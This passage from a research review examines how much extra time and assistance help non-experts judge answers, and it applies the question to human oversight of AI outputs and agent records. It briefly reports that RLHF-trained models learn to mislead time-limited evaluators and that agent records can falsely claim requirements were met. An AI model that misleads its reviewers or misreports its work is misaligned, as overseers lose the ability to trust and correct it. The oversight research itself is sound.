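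The non-experts chose how long to spend. Large bonuses for right answers encouraged them to keep trying, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain their low score. The experts seem to have needed less time, since a rough breakdown of the project's costs allows about 15 minutes for each expert's attempt.

Experts wrote the questions to defeat search engines, so the results can't show how often a search would answer an ordinary expert question. The problem is worse for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that developers now commonly use to test models. *Sanity Checks* reports that a question was included only if most of the non-experts got it wrong. Three non-experts answered each question, so at most one can have been right, and their accuracy on the subset can't exceed 33% however well they searched. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 34% and 65% as scores on Diamond,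 but they must come from a larger set. The same page lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a non-expert today would do far better by copying that model's answers than the original non-experts did by searching.

Experts also do poorly when researchers select questions for difficulty. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians 319 medical exam questions with five options each. A version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly, and the answers did not appear on the first page of Google results. The clinicians could search the web and reported a median of 29 minutes per question, but individual clinicians agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. Some official answers may have been wrong, and the clinicians also saw the model's mostly incorrect answers, which could have misled them. Still, if clinicians can score this low in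 their own profession, a low score alone doesn't prove that the people searching lacked expertise.

GPQA's non-experts also had to answer questions rather than evaluate reasoned answers. *FindTheFlaws* includes material for testing how well people evaluate such answers. For 191 of the Diamond questions, specialists checked or rewrote a correct step-by-step solution and a deceptive one. Recchia and colleagues asked them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and check calculations. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because a specialist could not write a good enough argument for any of the existing wrong ones. Some wrong options may therefore look plausible only until someone has to defend them, which would make evaluation easier than answering. But the researchers tested only language models, so it remains unclear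 how a layperson with half an hour would do.

### What a searcher has to know already

One GPQA question is about what researchers must do before docking an imaginary natural molecule called Xantheraquin. Docking is a computer simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein. Xantheraquin has several chiral centres, which are atoms whose neighbours can be arranged in mirror-image ways, and it can switch between forms called tautomers.

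Searching for "Xantheraquin", the most distinctive word in the question, is useless because the molecule doesn't exist. "Docking", "chiral" and "tautomer" would work better, and a persistent layperson would get to them. The next difficulty is recognising which results matter. Pages about chirality and tautomers will each tend to make their own topic sound important. The searcher has to decide which problem a chemist would deal with first, and may not find a page that compares them.

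A non-expert may also fail to notice a mistake in the question. One GPQA question asks about the Kraus operators of a quantum state. One of the experts who tested it pointed out that states don't have Kraus operators, which describe processes that change a state. Another noted that one could still find the intended answer by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions. A layperson who looked up Kraus operators would read about processes and might not know whether the question was wrong or they had misunderstood it.

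Researchers who check benchmarks face the same difficulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks* describes a statistical method for ranking questions by how suspicious their official answers look. The paper treats every GPQA answer as correct because non-experts could not reliably check them.

### Searching for a diagnosis

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) includes the before-and-after comparison that GPQA lacks. The researchers gave each of 5,000 American adults a description of one patient, less than 50 words long. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses and said how urgently the patient needed care. They then searched the web however they liked and answered again. The recorded time averaged 12.1 minutes.

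The share of participants who named the correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% before the search to 54.0% after it. Primary care physicians, who used no internet, were correct 95.7% of the time, so the search closed about 9% of the gap. Judgments of urgency didn't change significantly (74.5% correct before, 74.1% after). Most people (85%) didn't change their diagnosis. Of those who did, 478 went from wrong to right and 268 from right to wrong. Average confidence stayed the same.

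Every participant searched, so some of the small gain could come from thinking about the case a second time. Levine and Mehrotra also let participants decide how long to search, and the results can't show whether half an hour would have helped more.

Search helped much more in *Patients' Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, an experiment on minor ailments. Among the 155 participants who searched, diagnostic accuracy rose from 11% to 44%. After searching, 55 of them changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, and only four changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Another 34 participants thought they recognised the condition and didn't search, and only 26% of them were right.

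The difference between the studies may depend on what knowledge the participants lacked. One of the minor ailments was xanthelasma, yellowish deposits of fat on the eyelids. Few laypeople know the word, but anyone can describe the deposits and find the name with a search engine. In the larger study, half of the participants had already named the right condition, so the easiest improvements were no longer available. A GPQA question gives the searcher no everyday description to start from.

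### Searches that make false news more believable

Checking a news article is closer to evaluating an answer, because the reader already has a claim to accept or reject. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether searching helps people do this. Participants rated recent popular articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

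In two experiments, the researchers randomly chose who was asked to search. In the other three, the same people rated an article before and after searching. The researchers assigned the search but not its length. The table shows the change in percentage points after a search. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of true and false articles. It counts a judge as correct for rating a true article true or for not rating a false one true.

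| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Accuracy with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1 |
| New articles, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −2 |
| The same articles months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1 |
| COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 | −2 |
| New articles, separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +2 |

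Searching made people believe false articles more often in all five experiments. It usually made them believe true ones more often too, although those increases were not statistically significant in the second and fourth experiments. With equal numbers of true and false articles, searching would barely have changed overall accuracy. The first experiment had nearly three times as many ratings of true articles as of false ones, and with that mix the same changes raise accuracy by almost four points. How much searching helps therefore depends on how often the claims are true, just as trusting an AI more helps when it is usually right.

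In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article believed it after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their minds and rejected it.

For the last experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable news site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so people who copied it mostly found sites that repeated the story. About 9% of all searches were an article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

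The increase in belief occurred mainly among people who saw unreliable results. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove the results caused the belief, because participants chose their own search terms. Less digitally literate people, for example, were more likely to paste in the headline. But the comparison fits what happens on GPQA, where a searcher also has to take terms from the question without knowing which are useful.

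Giving people the material directly seems to work better than having them search for it. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports that people judged news more accurately when they could read the full article instead of just the headline and opening, and when they knew its source. Encouraging them to search increased their belief in both true and false news.

At least one experiment on searching had a more encouraging result. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared ways of asking liberal and conservative raters about 374 articles, and raters who looked for evidence first made better and less partisan judgments. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because a measure that covers all articles can improve when people believe more of the true ones, even if they also believe more of the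 false ones.

### Tips, pay and another half-minute

Professional fact-checkers search differently from most people. One of their methods is lateral reading, in which the reader leaves a website to find out who runs it, where the claim originated and whether anyone has already checked it, instead of studying the site closely. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a course that teaches this method.

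In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) tested a much shorter version of such training. Participants rated the scientific validity of one Facebook post. They could take as long as they wanted and search elsewhere. Some first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and looking beyond the first search results. Some were offered double pay for a correct rating, and some got both the pop-up and the offer.

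In the second of two experiments, which had 3,003 participants and used posts from little-known sources, the results were as follows.

| Condition | Median time on the post | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 seconds | 64.6% |
| Tips | 34 seconds | 66.2% |
| Double pay | 48 seconds | 71.2% |
| Tips and double pay | 58 seconds | 72.9% |

The tips alone did not significantly increase the share of correct ratings, although more people reported using the techniques. Higher pay had a clear effect. With both the tips and higher pay, corrected accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.46. The people offered more money took longer, but they may also have concentrated harder, so we can't tell whether the extra seconds caused the gain. Slower participants were also more accurate, but they too may have concentrated harder.

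Panizza and colleagues suggest that the pop-up was too brief, and point to earlier studies in which fuller training helped students and older people recognise disinformation. That seems plausible, since people spent a median of 11 seconds reading the pop-up. But even good training in source checking mainly teaches people whom to trust. In the first experiment, two posts reported the same scientific article in similar words. Participants judged the post from BBC News correctly 90.7% of the time, and the one from the *Daily Mail*, a newspaper that few of them trusted, 77.3% of the time. The options in a GPQA question have no publisher to investigate. Lateral reading could help a searcher choose a good chemistry website, but it could not help them apply the information there to an unfamiliar problem.

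### Many quick ratings instead of one long search

An employer can also divide half an hour of labour among many short judgments. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. A group of 1,128 Americans each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening, without doing any research. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

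The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average rating of eight laypeople who also saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. When Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26 laypeople to classify articles as true or not, the classifications were correct about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% of the time otherwise.

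The comparison of correlations slightly overstates how well the crowd did. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd was compared with an average of three, which is less noisy and so easier to agree with. If all fact-checkers agreed with each other equally well, a fourth would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the first three. Twenty-two laypeople came close to that without reading past the opening, which is still impressive.

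Pooled ratings may improve further if each rater does research first. University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) reports that a large panel of laypeople who had each searched the web would make better judgments than a small panel of journalists. A crowd's apparent performance also depends on which experts it is compared with. Bhuiyan (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had journalists and scientists rate the same 50 articles about climate science and found that the two groups applied different criteria.

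Pooling judgments works if people's mistakes are scattered enough to cancel out. Most adults have some sense of which headlines sound wrong, and averaging their judgments reveals it. But GPQA's wrong options may lead many non-experts to make the same mistake. Suppose that 34% of non-experts choose the right answer to a question, 40% choose one tempting wrong answer, and the rest are split between the other two. One person picked at random has a 34% chance of being right, but a vote among a thousand would almost always pick the tempting wrong answer.

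## Reviewing long AI answers, research reports and agent records

The people who tested GPQA chose between four short options. Someone who supervises an AI system in 2026 is more likely to receive a legal memo, a report that summarises dozens of papers, or the record of a task carried out by an agent, an AI system that acts by itself, for example by operating a web browser. These outputs come without a list of alternatives. They can contain one error among many correct statements, or they can be free of false statements and still omit something the reader needed.

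Recent studies of such reviews recorded how long people took, and some set a loose time limit, but they did not randomly assign reviewers different amounts of time.

### How long experts take

Researchers measure non-experts against experts, but experts often work quickly too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or drafting questions for a client. The researchers encouraged them to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, but the lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose the better of two answers and 4.7 minutes to score one answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for the task.

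To create an intended order of quality, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions of each answer. When lawyers compared two versions, they preferred the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. When they scored versions against the rubric, the higher-level one scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Corrected for guessing, these figures are only 0.34 and 0.08. An answer written to be "excellent" isn't always better than one written to be "good", so the low figures don't show that the lawyers were incompetent. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order less often (55.7%) than those with four to seven years (74.3%), possibly because they had different standards.

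The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues later replaced the lower-level answer in 300 pairs with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer, and twelve of the lawyers judged the pairs again. The share of verdicts for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so preferring them was not necessarily a mistake, but two minutes is little time to check. In half of the original comparisons, the answers differed in length by about 600 words or more, and the extra words alone take three minutes to read at the speed assumed for QuALITY. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so lawyers could save some reading the second time.

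Reviewers of research reports took longer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five people with postgraduate degrees, four of them computer scientists, to rank reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. Reading and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes on average, or about 15 minutes each. Even so, when two experts compared the same pair of reports, they agreed on which was better, or that the two were tied, only 55% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when the researchers counted only comparisons between a strong system and a weak one, so many disagreements were probably about reports of similar quality.

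With so little agreement among experts, there is no reliable expert accuracy from which to calculate the share of the gap closed.

### Checking what an agent did

Some agent tasks do have a right answer, such as how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. To check an answer, they mostly needed facts from websites rather than professional training.

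In the first study, participants gave tasks to a web-browsing agent and supervised it through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, each action and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three worked out the right total. Many participants complained that the record was too long and repetitive to review.

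The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. "Flowchart" showed the agent's steps as a diagram. "Citation" gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. "Specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was always available. Participants took as long as they wanted within a one-hour session.

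| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People were most accurate with Specification, the display that took them longest, and they opened the full record more often with it. The extra two minutes may have helped, but each display had its own three tasks, and Specification's may have been easier to judge. The times also include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. About two thirds of the answers were wrong, so a participant who rejected every answer would have scored 66%, higher than people scored with Flowchart or Citation.

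Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why Flowchart did worst, since a diagram of the steps can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification list with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a plain version of the record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely. A timer turned red after five minutes, but they could continue. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and tasks, which makes the comparison fairer than in the second study.

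| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct verdicts were on right answers, which people using the plain record sometimes rejected. The new interface did help people catch errors sooner, after an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

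The change in confidence is more worrying. With the plain record, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an employer could have sent the hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. There were only 11 wrongly accepted answers in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible cause, which the researchers also suggest, is that requirements still got a green tick when the agent's record wrongly described them as met.

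### Who gives way to a model's verdict

A reviewer may also see another model's opinion of the output. Hwang and colleagues studied how experts respond to such opinions, and whether their response depends on how well they know the exact question.

In the "near-expert" setting, four computer scientists chose questions within or near their field from an existing list. In the "deep-expert" setting, all five reviewers wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Both groups evaluated AI-written reports in detail, which took about 90 minutes for three reports. Their tasks included marking passages that did not help to answer the question, and a language model marked such passages too.

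The researchers then returned to 20 questions, ten from each setting, on which the reviewers and the model had disagreed most. They showed the reviewers 151 disputed judgments about relevance, along with the model's reasoning where available. For each, the reviewer could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings, reviewers kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the model's verdict significantly more often than deep experts did (p = 0.004), and deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

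Hwang and colleagues explain that a near-expert may not know the details of the topic, so the model's reasoning can tell them something new, while someone who wrote the question already knows what they wanted to find out. This seems right. The four computer scientists worked in both settings, so the difference probably isn't just due to some people being more deferential. However, the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value, because the test treats 151 judgments by five people as independent.

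The study also can't show whether switching improved the verdicts, because it had no answer key for relevance. It counted a near-expert as switching whether they had learned from a good explanation or given way to a bad one. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing the AI's verdict helped people only when the verdict was right. A second look that comes with a model's explanation is therefore not an independent check. An employer who wants the reviewer's own opinion should record it before showing the model's.

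The model's overall ratings agreed with near-experts' preferences on 65% of pairs of reports and with deep experts' on 57%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model's judgments are more like a near-expert's than a deep expert's, but this general conclusion needs more evidence. With 60 and 75 pairs, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, and the two settings used different questions. On relevance, the model's ratings agreed more with deep experts (55%) than with near-experts (43%).

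### Critiques of critiques

A reviewer can read what others have said about a long answer instead of reading it from scratch. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still.

They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators. At the first level, a person answered a multiple-choice question and explained the solution. At the second, another person read two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third, someone read both answers and two critiques. Two of the tasks had a fourth level, where the person also read two critiques of critiques. Each task had 64 questions from Chinese exams. Each cell below gives accuracy, average confidence on a five-point scale,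 and average minutes.

| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49%, 3.07, 18.4 | 58%, 3.25, 17.0 | 61%, 3.52, 15.8 | 67%, 3.77, 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 66%, 3.20, 14.6 | 83%, 3.86, 14.6 | 91%, 3.98, 15.5 | 94%, 4.03, 14.1 |
| Chinese reading | 72%, 3.82, 17.8 | 79%, 4.03, 13.9 | 84%, 4.08, 10.3 | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65%, 3.89, 16.7 | 75%, 4.21, 16.0 | 80%, 4.31, 15.0 | not tested |
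| Civil service exam | 70%, 3.83, 16.3 | 84%, 4.03, 15.5 | 86%, 4.03, 12.6 | not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, confidence rose or stayed the same, and the last reviewer usually needed less time than the person who had answered the question. But that reviewer relied on everyone else's work, and for English reading the whole chain of seven people took almost two hours per question. Seven people answering independently and voting would have needed slightly more time and got 57% right, ten points less than the chain. In mathematics, the chain scored eight points higher than the vote. The last reviewers did not simply follow the majority, because the most common answer in the material they read would have scored 60% in English and 88% in mathematics.

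Much of the benefit came from the first critique. Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with a vote among ordinary critiques that took similar effort. The critiques of critiques were ahead by at most four points, or two to three questions out of 64, and made almost no difference in two of the five tasks.

The same people then judged AI-written material on harder questions, which the models answered better than the people did. Two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques. The table cells again show accuracy, confidence and time in minutes.

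| Task and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44%, 2.19, 23.2 | 53%, 2.58, 22.9 | 56%, 3.16, 23.9 | 55%, 3.11, 16.6 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44%, 2.19, 23.2 | 69%, 3.38, 25.4 | 70%, 3.63, 21.3 | 66%, 3.47, 22.9 |
| English, smaller model | 34%, 3.23, 22.4 | 59%, 3.75, 17.6 | 67%, 3.77, 18.1 | 64%, 3.80, 16.5 |
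| English, larger model | 34%, 3.23, 22.4 | 67%, 3.88, 16.6 | 64%, 3.86, 15.5 | 72%, 3.81, 16.9 |

Several average times exceed the guidelines' limit of 20 minutes per question, so the annotators evidently had some freedom in how they used their working hours.

Reading the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 9 to 33 points. They could have got most of that gain by simply accepting the AI's answers, because they scored only 2 to 7 points higher than the AI did. Reading critiques as well added about two points on average. The highest level added nothing, and accuracy fell in three of the four cases. Each of these changes amounts to a few questions and could easily be chance. In mathematics with the smaller model, AI critiques raised confidence from 2.58 to 3.16, while the number of correct answers rose by about two.

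Wen and colleagues argue that critiques let people supervise models that outperform them. Their experiment with human critics supports this better than the one with AI critics. Different people wrote the human answers and critiques, so a critic could know things that the people who wrote the answers didn't. When a single model writes both, its critiques may repeat the mistakes in its answers.

### When a longer review finds errors

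In the third agent study, reviewers spent about as long on the wrong answers they accepted as on the ones they caught. The averages were 252 and 271 seconds with the plain record, and 234 and 230 seconds with the new interface. They often checked what was easy to check, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, when the error was elsewhere.

Omissions are harder to find, because the record contains only what the agent looked at. One participant wanted to know whether the agent had searched thoroughly, but said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Ten more minutes might have answered that question, but only if the participant had used a search engine instead of rereading the record.

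The lawyers' results fit this pattern. When comparing two answers, they followed the intended order in 70.8% of the slower evaluations and 64.9% of the faster ones. With rubrics, the figures were 54.4% and 53.7%. The lawyers chose their own pace, so time may not have caused the six-point difference. But extra time would plausibly matter less with a rubric. Answers from different quality levels received the same number of points on about three quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria, so scoring those criteria more carefully may not have helped much to tell the answers apart.

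Reviewers can be strict when they have a narrow question and the relevant evidence in front of them. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues gave 15 AI researchers 80 claims from AI-written reports, each with excerpts from the sources it cited. The researchers' judgments of whether the sources fully supported a claim matched a model's 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the researcher rated the support incomplete and the model rated it full. The researchers weren't necessarily right, but they could base their objections on specific excerpts.

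A longer review is therefore most likely to find an error if the reviewer spends the time on evidence that could contradict the answer and knows enough to recognise a contradiction. A reviewer who spends the time on more material from the same system, such as its plan, check marks or explanation, may only become more confident, as many assisted participants did in the 2022 sandwiching experiment.

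A review procedure may also become less reliable once its verdicts influence the model's training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval can make evaluators with only a few minutes more likely to accept its wrong answers. An employer who has tested a five-minute review on one model should therefore test it again after the model is trained further.

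Such a test could also vary the time. Reviewers would judge answers that the experimenter already knows to be right or wrong, with a randomly assigned limit of five or twenty minutes, and report their confidence. Reviewers in the third agent study caught 54% of the wrong answers. An experimenter would need about 140 wrong answers at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70%. With an equal number of right answers, the reviewing would take at most 120 hours, about half the time the lawyers spent on *JudgmentBench*.

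## What the experiments share and where they differ

People who reviewed an agent's work in 2026 took about four minutes per answer and were right 73% of the time. The non-experts who tested GPQA in 2023 took more than thirty minutes and were right 34% of the time. These results don't isolate the effect of time, because the questions, the number of options and the available material also differed. The table lists these differences for the main experiments that report an accuracy. "Assigned" means that the experimenters set the time limit, and "chosen" means that judges mostly decided how long to take.

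| Study | What the judges lacked | Time per answer | Help | Accuracy (%) | Experts (%) | Chance (%) | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 2021 | The story | 45 seconds, assigned | None | 48.2 | 93.5 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | The story | 90 seconds with the story, assigned | None | 62.5–70.2 | not tested | 50 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Same | The story | Same | Quotations | 72.3–74.0 | not tested | 50 | 0.45–0.48 |
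| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | The story | 5 minutes, assigned | Quotations | 79 | not tested | 50 | 0.58 |
| Same | The story | Same | Quotations and arguments | 76 | not tested | 50 | 0.52 |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | The story | 5 minutes, assigned | None | 48.6 | 93.5 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Same | The story | Same | AI assistant | 76.8 | 93.5 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | The story | 2.7 rounds on average, chosen | Debate | 84 | 92.5 | 50 | 0.68 |
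| Same | The story | 4.0 rounds on average, chosen | Consultancy | 74 | 92.5 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | The story | Chosen | None | 60 | not tested | 50 | 0.20 |
| Same | The story | Three rounds assigned, reading time chosen | AI debate | 88 | not tested | 50 | 0.76 |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Exam knowledge | Chosen | None | 57.2 | 90.0 | 25 | 0.43 |
| Same | Exam knowledge | Chosen | AI assistant | 75.4 | 90.0 | 25 | 0.67 |
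| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Law, medicine or Lojban | About 7 minutes, chosen | AI assistant | 71 | not tested | 50 | 0.42 |
| Same, second experiment | Law, medicine or Lojban | About 20 minutes, a shared target | Web | 73 | not tested | 50 | 0.46 |
| Rein and colleagues, 2023 | Graduate-level science | Over 30 minutes, chosen | Web | 34 | 65 | 25 | 0.12 |
| Levine and Mehrotra, 2021 | Medical training | About 12 minutes, chosen | Web | 54.0 | 95.7 | no options | – |
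| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026 | Facts from websites | About 4 minutes, chosen | Agent's record and web | 73 | not tested | 50 | 0.46 |

The October 2022 figures are for first judgments under the milder bonus scheme and count each abstention as a coin toss. The 92.5% for Michael's experiment and the 90% for exam questions are estimates. The 2019 physics debates are missing because the team published no accuracy figures.

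### Where two times can be compared

Most of these experiments tested only one time limit, or changed the help people got along with the time, so they can't show how much of the gap between non-experts and experts closes with more time alone. Levine and Mehrotra come closest to a fair comparison. They asked the same people about the same patient before and after a search, and the search closed about 9% of the gap between those people and physicians.

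For stories, the timed and untimed results come from different studies. In the 2022 study, unaided readers with five minutes had a corrected accuracy of 0.31, while untimed readers in the 2021 study had 0.91. The studies used different readers and different samples of questions.

The 45-second readers also scored 0.31. Taken at face value, the first four extra minutes closed none of the gap, and the next twenty or so closed all of it. That would be surprisingly abrupt, and the difference between the groups may hide a gain from the first few minutes. But accuracy doesn't have to rise in proportion to time. A reader who has seen a fifth of a story may still be unable to say why a character changed his mind at the end.

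### Missing text and missing knowledge

Much of the table can be explained by what the judge is missing. Extra time helps when the missing material is in front of the judge and the judge can understand it, as with the stories. It helps little when the judge lacks background knowledge, as with GPQA. The 2022 exam questions also fit this explanation, since unaided people with unlimited time remained far below the expert estimate on them.

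Debate fits too, if the debaters' quotations count as material given to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found a similar pattern with language models as judges. Debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked a text, but results were mixed in subjects such as mathematics and coding. However, that experiment tested the effect of help rather than time.

Several results don't fit the explanation well. In October 2022, judges who had quotations and the whole story were no more accurate with up to five extra minutes, at least under the milder bonus scheme. Perhaps they had stopped looking, but that would mean readable material and enough time did not by themselves improve accuracy.

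In the 2023 research on false news, people could understand the articles and the search results, yet searching made them more likely to believe false articles. They lacked a way to tell which sources to trust. In the 2026 agent study, reviewers could also understand the records but often spent their time on the wrong parts.

Other results conflict with the second half of the explanation. Laypeople diagnosed minor ailments much better after a web search, and two of the ten unaided searchers in Recchia and colleagues' study did very well on questions that covered law and medicine. Professional training evidently matters little when a question depends on one fact that a layperson can find and recognise.

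Whether judges can understand the material also has to be tested separately from whether extra time helps them. If the only evidence that they couldn't understand it is that extra time didn't help, no result can contradict the explanation. An experimenter could give some judges the decisive passage and ask them to answer. If they still failed, the difficulty would be knowledge or reasoning rather than search, and giving the other judges more time to find that passage would be unlikely to help.

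That test would work less well for questions without a decisive passage. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found the assistant more useful for facts than for interpretation. When they asked about a story's message, the assistant was more likely to invent events or rely on weak hints in the text. Both kinds of question concern the same story, so access to the text can't explain the difference.

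The amount of time may matter as much as the kind of material. Half an hour is enough to read a whole story, but a science degree takes thousands of hours. GPQA's non-experts may have been learning chemistry at a good rate but had too much left to learn. These two explanations predict different results for someone who studies the subject for a month, but the experiments in the table are too short to test them.

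### How much chess skill five minutes replace

Chess makes it possible to measure both skill and thinking time. Players have Elo ratings calculated from their results. Computer programs that play better than any human can assess their moves. According to *depth of satisficing* (2015), a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win.

*The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, 2012) compared the moves that players first preferred with the ones they finally chose. Each problem was tactical and had one clearly best move. Experts and less skilled players both improved significantly with extra thought, on both easy and difficult problems. If both groups improve, giving everyone more time won't necessarily shrink the difference between them.

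*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports a similar experiment with 34 players in three groups. The average rating was 1,659 in the weakest group, 2,227 in the middle group and 2,506 among the masters. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down a move. They then spent 45 seconds listing other candidates and four more minutes calculating, and could keep or change the original move. Two grandmasters, who also consulted a chess program, rated the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move.

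The average score across all players rose from 3.05 after 15 seconds to 3.36 after about five minutes. Averaged over both times, the three groups scored 2.60, 3.26 and 3.75. The researchers found no difference between the masters' quick and slow choices, so nearly all of the gain came from the other 24 players. If those 24 players improved equally, each gained about 0.44 points (0.31 × 34/24).

On that assumption, the weakest group improved from about 2.38 to 2.82, closing about a third of its initial gap to the masters. The middle group improved from about 3.04 to 3.48, closing about three fifths of its gap. This gain of 0.44 corresponds to roughly 250 to 380 rating points, given that the weakest and middle groups differed by 0.66 points in move quality and 568 in rating, and the middle group and the masters by 0.49 and 279.

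That is a large gain for less than five minutes, since a player with a 250-point advantage should take about 81% of the points. But the estimate depends on four positions and an imprecise five-point scale, and it assumes a shared gain. The evidence that weaker players benefited more than masters is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Moxley and colleagues' stronger players, who did benefit, had an average rating of 2,194, close to that of the middle group here, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

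Extra time significantly improved tactical moves but not strategic ones. In a tactical position, a player can often calculate a short sequence and see that it wins. Strategic choices depend more on long-term plans, and the researchers suggest that these choices require less calculation and offer fewer chances for a serious mistake. The result supports the idea that extra time helps most when the judge can check an answer directly, although the test included only two positions of each type.

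Experience also affects which moves players consider. The masters' first candidate was on average better than their second and third, while the other groups showed no such order. In a replication with somewhat lower-rated players, Raab et al. also found no clear advantage for the first move. Someone without reliable intuitions has to spend time comparing more possibilities and may still miss the best one. The remaining difference can be large. In an older experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a world champion understood more about strategic positions after five seconds than a candidate master did after fifteen minutes.

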